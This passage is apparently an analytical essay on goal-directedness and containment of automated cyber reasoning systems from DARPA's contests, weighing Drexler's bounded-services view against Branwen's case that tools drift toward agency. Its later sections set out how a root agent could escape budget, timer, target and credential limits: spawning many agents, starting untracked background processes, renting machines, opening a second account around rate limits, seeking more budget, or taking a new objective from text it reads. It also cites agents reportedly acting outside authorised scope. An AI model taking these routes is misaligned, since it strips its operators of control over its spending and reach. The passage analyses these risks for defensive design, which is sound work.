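If the designers had wanted something different, almost everything else would have changed, because they wrote the priorities, the prompts and the submission rule. They are also the only candidates who clearly adapted to a new scoring rule. In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, a system got credit for a patch only if it had produced its own proof of the vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers dropped this requirement because it penalised systems that were good at patching but poor at finding bugs. In the final, three of the seven systems submitted patches without a proof, presumably because their designers knew such patches could now score.

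The thermostat argument applies here on a larger scale. Meister alone would not have responded if patches had been worthless, but Meister and Team Shellphish together would have. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and Meister fits that description well.

The difficulty is that the designers could not change any priorities once the scored round began. If patches had lost their value on the second day, the designers would have known what to do but been unable to do it. Their goals explain why the system behaved as it did, but they did not make the running system able to adapt.

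There is also no obvious reason to trace the goal back only as far as the designers. They wanted points because the organisers awarded them, and the organisers valued each kind of submission by how much time it would save a software developer. A patch earned more than a proof that a problem existed, because the patch solved the problem. If a goal belongs to whoever supplied the reason for it, the goal of a cyber reasoning system might belong to DARPA, or to the people who maintain the software.

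### The case for the whole system

Each part of a cyber reasoning system has a narrower objective than finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Kenton and colleagues describe a standard reinforcement learning design with the same feature, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's objective is an accurate prediction. A detailed model of this design contains two agents, neither of which has the reward itself as its objective. A coarser model, which includes only the action, its effect on the world and the reward, contains one agent that pursues the reward.

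They warn that a model of the wrong parts can be misleading. If the critic is the only agent in the diagram, a standard analysis would wrongly show that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. An observer who looked only at Meister could be misled in a similar way, because Meister took in a list of numbers and started jobs, and nothing in that behaviour concerned vulnerabilities.

Dennett's thermostat example also supports this view. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, because only its wiring connects it to the temperature of a room. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another job that the device could do, and more reasonable to say that its internal states are about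 heat.

Meister resembles the simple thermostat. A loop that sorts jobs by priority could schedule film rendering or weather forecasts if other programs supplied the jobs. The complete system, with its fuzzers, sanitizers, exploit tools and patchers, would be of little use except for attacking and repairing software. The complete system also satisfies the unity condition much better than Meister. It can reach a bug by mutating inputs or by solving for the values that pass a check, and later systems could also have a model write the input. These methods work in different ways but have an obvious purpose in common.

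The whole system can also keep working when its parts fail, which is a familiar sign of goal-directedness. Mechanical Phish could lose much of its cluster and continue, and Atlantis had a second subsystem in case the first broke. No fuzzer or scheduler could make up for such losses alone. But each team had to build this robustness, and Lacrosse shows that a system can have all the right parts and still lack it.

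One objection to the whole-system view is that it makes the question too easy. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find different agents, or none, depending on how coarse the model is. Drawing the boundary around the entire system captures whatever goal-directedness is inside it, but doesn't identify which parts are responsible. The substitutions provide some of that detail by showing that the submission rule could redirect the finished work and the scheduler could shut down one kind of work altogether, while changing the model did not change the aims.

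The patch counterfactual also limits which goal the whole system can have. If patches had stopped earning points, Mechanical Phish would have kept writing and submitting them unless its designers intervened, because no component connected patches to their value. If the whole system pursued anything, it pursued working exploits and patched programs. Points were the designers' goal, and the system served that goal only while the scoring rule stayed close to what they had expected. A system whose orchestrator read the scoring rule and controlled the budget could have points as its own goal, and the allocating layer would be the reason it did.

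## Whether a bounded budget bounds the system

Someone else set the targets, resources and deadline for every system in the two finals. A fixed budget limits what a system can do, whatever it is pursuing. But an older dispute concerns whether such limits are enough to keep capable software under control. One side argues that software can become very capable while each part keeps to a limited task. The other argues that competition pushes software towards acting on its own, starting with choosing what to compute, which is all a scheduler does.

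### Services with limits

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, took the first position. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as services, rather than as a single agent with its own goals, as many writers had assumed. The LessWrong forum's reference page *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

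In Drexler's example of translation, the system receives a text and returns a translation, and then the task is over. A better translator may need to know a lot of chemistry or history, but it doesn't need to plan for the future state of the world. Building the translator is a separate task, which also ends. Drexler argues that many such services together could supply any ability a general agent could, and that some of them would coordinate the others. On this view, a scheduler is one of these coordinating services.

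Drexler gives two reasons to expect the limits to hold. The first is that people can control what crosses a component's boundary even if they don't understand what happens inside, and a component can't pass on information it never had. The second is that a competitive system has to deliver results with limited time and resources, so optimisation tends to remove anything that doesn't help with the task. Well-optimised components, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A component might still do things nobody knows about, but he argues that these won't be both resource-intensive and irrelevant to the external objective.

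The argument from competition depends on resources being scarce, but money mostly wasn't scarce in 2025. Irrelevant work can also be cheap, since one per cent of a team's model credits would pay for almost 1,400 calls at $0.36 each. FuzzingBrain's calls about unreachable code were both costly and irrelevant. The team corrected the fault, as Drexler would predict, but only after the credits had run out.

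*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply from more than four years later, objects that his report neglected foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had suggested a future in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task. Foundation models weaken the argument about boundaries. Drexler expected a system to lack abilities far from its task, just as a vision system can't prove theorems. But a general model that can write a patch can probably also write an exploit or a persuasive email. If so, the limits on a worker have to come mainly from restrictions on what it can access.

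### Choosing computations as a form of action

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen responds to Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents by arguing that competition favours agents. In Karnofsky's terms, both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool shows the answer to a person and an agent carries it out. His example of a tool is Google Maps. Meister, the 2016 scheduler, would count as an agent because it worked out which jobs ranked highest and started them without asking anyone, though most of its actions were just more computations.

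Branwen counts those too, and his argument is partly economic. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process. DARPA's contests left no choice about human review because they excluded people altogether.

The other part of the argument is that agents will be better at thinking. The methods that let software learn how to act can also teach it which parts of an input to examine, how long to work on a problem, and what data to collect next. Branwen cites Google's Jeff Dean, who listed decisions that programmers usually leave to rules of thumb but that software could learn to make. They include which jobs to run on the same machine and which to preempt. Meister used fixed rules for both.

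Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is just a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for exploring to be worthwhile. A scheduler for fuzzers may have neither, because the returns from fuzzing are erratic and a project in the 2025 final could end after six hours. Branwen acknowledges that adaptive systems are harder to build, which was a serious drawback in a contest where many systems broke down.

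One of Branwen's examples suggests that a small amount of choice can provide most of the benefit. If jobs join queues at random, some queues become very long. If each job instead joins the shorter of two random queues, the longest expected delay falls sharply, and choosing among three or more adds much less. So competition may favor some discretion without favoring ever more of it.

But Branwen also claims that "agent AIs want more agency", and quotes a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on how this might happen. Software that manages its own search would plan which areas to explore first and how best to use its computing resources. If it were capable enough, it might find a plan that starts with acquiring more computing resources. *Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about a planner limited to its controller's resources. The planner is itself one of those resources,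 and an unusually effective one, so the best plan is likely to give it a larger role. A budget wouldn't rule out this plan, because the plan stays within it.

The two sides are closer on schedulers than on AI in general. Drexler accepts that the need for speed can favour handing tactical decisions to software. He argues that competition provides little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because their quality matters more than their speed and people can choose from options that software suggests. Choosing the next fuzzing job is clearly tactical. The two sides still disagree about whether software that gets better at such choices will also be given, or take, more control over its resources and aims.

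### The open agency model

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, written after large language models had become widespread, proposes a way to organise them for large tasks. People give a goal to several models, which propose different plans. Other models help people compare the plans. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results and guide revisions. The same powerful model could fill any or all of these roles, so the proposal doesn't depend on narrow models.

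FuzzingBrain V2 also separates planning from the rest of the work, but it carries out a single model's plan without comparing it with another.

Drexler contrasts an agent with open-ended goals, which may secretly plan to gain power, with an open agency, whose tasks have limits on time and money. A commenter on Drexler's essay points out that a builder could put the same limits on a single agent. This seems right, so any advantage of an open agency has to come from separating the roles.

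Another commenter argues that choosing among finished plans gives people little control. Picking one of N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits about what the person wants. A choice among four billion plans therefore conveys at most about 32 bits, while a plan for an advanced task would contain thousands of bytes. Choosing among eight plans for dividing a contest budget would convey at most three bits. That choice might settle whether the system favoured patching or fuzzing, but the model would have decided almost everything else. The commenter suggests giving repeated feedback as the plan develops, which would convey much more.

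The objection most relevant to schedulers comes from Drexler's critic, who argues that even if every component is mostly aligned, the whole system faces "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget". Someone replied that there is also pressure the other way, since a deceptive answer leaves a record and people will stop using a model they catch deceiving them. The critic answered that the concern was about the system as a whole and did not depend on any component lying.

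A hypothetical example shows where the pressure comes from. A scheduler has $50 left, which it estimates will earn 10 points, and another $50 would earn 4 more. Asking for the extra $50 costs $0.10 in model calls and has a 50% chance of success.

value of asking = 0.5 × 4 = 2 points

value of $0.10 of ordinary work = 0.10 × (10 / 50) = 0.02 points

Asking for more budget is worth 100 times as much as ordinary work at the same price, so a scheduler that ranked its options by expected points would ask first, even without any desire for power. Meister would never have asked, because none of its creator components could propose a request as a job. The incentive to ask was also weak in 2025, when more money would have added little.

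### What better scheduling would have required

If better scheduling always required more agency, the faults in the two finals should be hard to fix without it. Most have simpler remedies.

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish patched everything | A better guess at how many programs opponents would exploit | Better estimates |
| FuzzingBrain attacked unreachable code | Checking which code each fuzzer can reach | Better estimates |
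| A greedy rule starves fuzzing | Credit for the patches that fuzzing makes possible | Planning one job further ahead |
| Atlantis spread spending evenly over each project's window | Comparing early and late spending | Planning up to the deadline |
| Atlantis split machines equally between two subsystems | Moving machines to the more productive one | More discretion over machines it already has |

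The third row describes a hypothetical fault from the earlier example, and the others come from the contests. Planning is hard to separate from estimating, because a designer can include the value of later patches in a single number so that the scheduler only has to look one step ahead. In either case, the planning doesn't have to extend beyond the deadline, because nothing a system does after that can score.

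The last row requires more discretion, which supports Branwen, but that discretion covers only how to divide resources the system already has. None of the remedies involves choosing new targets or obtaining a larger budget.

Rate limits are a harder case. BugBuster hit its providers' limits in an exhibition round. Opening a second account could get around such a limit and raise the score, but the builders had not authorised that. A scheduler can improve without this option. But if it had the option and its only goal were points, better planning would make it more likely to open the account.

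The contests therefore support Branwen on the narrow point that choosing computations well is useful, though the measured gains were often small. They provide little evidence on whether this discretion spreads beyond the choice of computations, because the organisers fixed the targets, money and time for everyone. A team couldn't win by letting its system choose its own targets. A company selling security software might benefit from doing so if its customers preferred a product that needed less direction.

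### Five separate limits

When people call a system bounded, they may mean that its resources or running time are limited, that it can work only on certain targets or reach the outside world only in certain ways, or that it cannot change its own budget or objective. A system can have some of these limits without having the others.

| Limit | Does a spending cap enforce it? | What else can enforce it |
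|---|---|---|
| Amount spent | Yes, if every purchase goes through the cap | Fixed allocations of processors and memory |
| Duration | Only while the work keeps costing money | An external timer that stops every process |
| Permitted targets | No | Control over which files and addresses the system can reach |
| Channels to the outside | No | Network isolation, and a separate check on what leaves |
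| Power to change the budget or objective | No | Keeping settings and credentials out of the system's reach |

OSS-CRS, the framework with the metering proxy, has mechanisms relevant to all five. Its cap on model spending limits duration only indirectly. A $50 budget lasts three minutes at $1,000 an hour and 50 hours at $1 an hour. The cap never stops a fuzzer that runs on the operator's own machine without calling a model. Chin and colleagues therefore let the operator set a timeout or stop a run by hand.

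The operator also names the target, and can supply a code change or a bug report to narrow the search. These inputs guide the search but don't prevent the system from looking elsewhere. Running the system in a container that holds a copy of the project and has no route to anyone's live servers limits it more firmly.

OSS-CRS puts each system on a separate network and allows them to exchange results only through files. Chin and colleagues did this to prevent conflicts over network ports and bandwidth, simplify access control and make comparisons fair. Keeping the systems off the internet requires a further restriction. Patches reached the maintainers of real projects only through the researchers, who reviewed each one before sending it. In the 2016 final, Mechanical Phish sent submissions to DARPA only through a component called Ambassador.

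The fifth limit depends on who holds the credentials. In OSS-CRS, both the budget setting and the proxy are outside the system. Atlantis could add machines during the 2025 final by calling Microsoft's cloud service directly, and its own allocator had to keep the total cost within budget. DARPA's penalty for overspending gave the team a strong reason to get this right, but it would not have stopped a faulty allocator from exceeding the budget.

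A spending cap also applies equally to money spent on an authorised test and money spent on an attack on someone else's server. This is a practical concern because agents in cyber evaluations in 2026 acted outside their authorised scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR.

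### Replacing fixed priorities with a model

A team could replace a scheduler like Meister with a root agent like the one Zellic proposed, which starts other agents and gives them goals. No finalist is known to have tried both arrangements under the same limits, so the effects of the change described below are predictions based on how the components work.

If agents could start other agents, a spending cap enforced by a separate proxy would still hold, but the system could reach it much faster. If each agent started three others, for ten levels below the root, there would be 88,573 agents. At $0.50 each, the cost of one of RoboDuck's investigations, they would use about $44,000 of a team's $50,000 in credits. The proxy would eventually block further calls, but it couldn't check which of the earlier ones had been useful. Limiting the number of agents, or giving each branch a smaller budget,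 would help.

An external timer would also still work if it stopped everything the system had started. That is fairly easy with fixed code, because the designers know every kind of job it can launch. But a root agent with command-line access could start a background process or rent a machine that the timer was not set up to stop. The operator would then need to shut down the whole environment and the cloud account behind it, because the root agent might miss some of its workers if asked to stop them.

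The limit on targets would probably change the most. Meister could not name a target outside the game's database. A root agent writes its instructions in ordinary language, so it can name any target it has read about. While investigating a bug, for example, it might test a website that the project's documentation mentions. A prompt that forbids this would reduce the risk, but running the agent on a network that can't reach the website would be a much stronger safeguard.

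The system's channels to the outside can stay the same if ordinary code continues to control submissions and network access. They would change if the team gave the root agent a tool for making submissions. The agent could then use what it had learned during the run to decide which patches to hold back, which might work better than the fixed waiting times of 2025. But a single mistake about the goal could affect both the work and what leaves the system. Model calls are also an outside channel, because the prompts go to another company unless the team runs its own models.

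The last limit would change because a sentence in a root agent's prompt can give it a new objective. The agent also reads source code, error messages and reports from other agents, and a sentence in any of these could change its objective too. With fixed priorities, such text can't change the objective because the scheduler never interprets it. A team can still keep the budget out of the root agent's control by withholding the credentials needed to raise it. The agent could ask for more money, and a person or a separate program would decide whether to grant it, much as Drexler separates proposing a plan from approving one.
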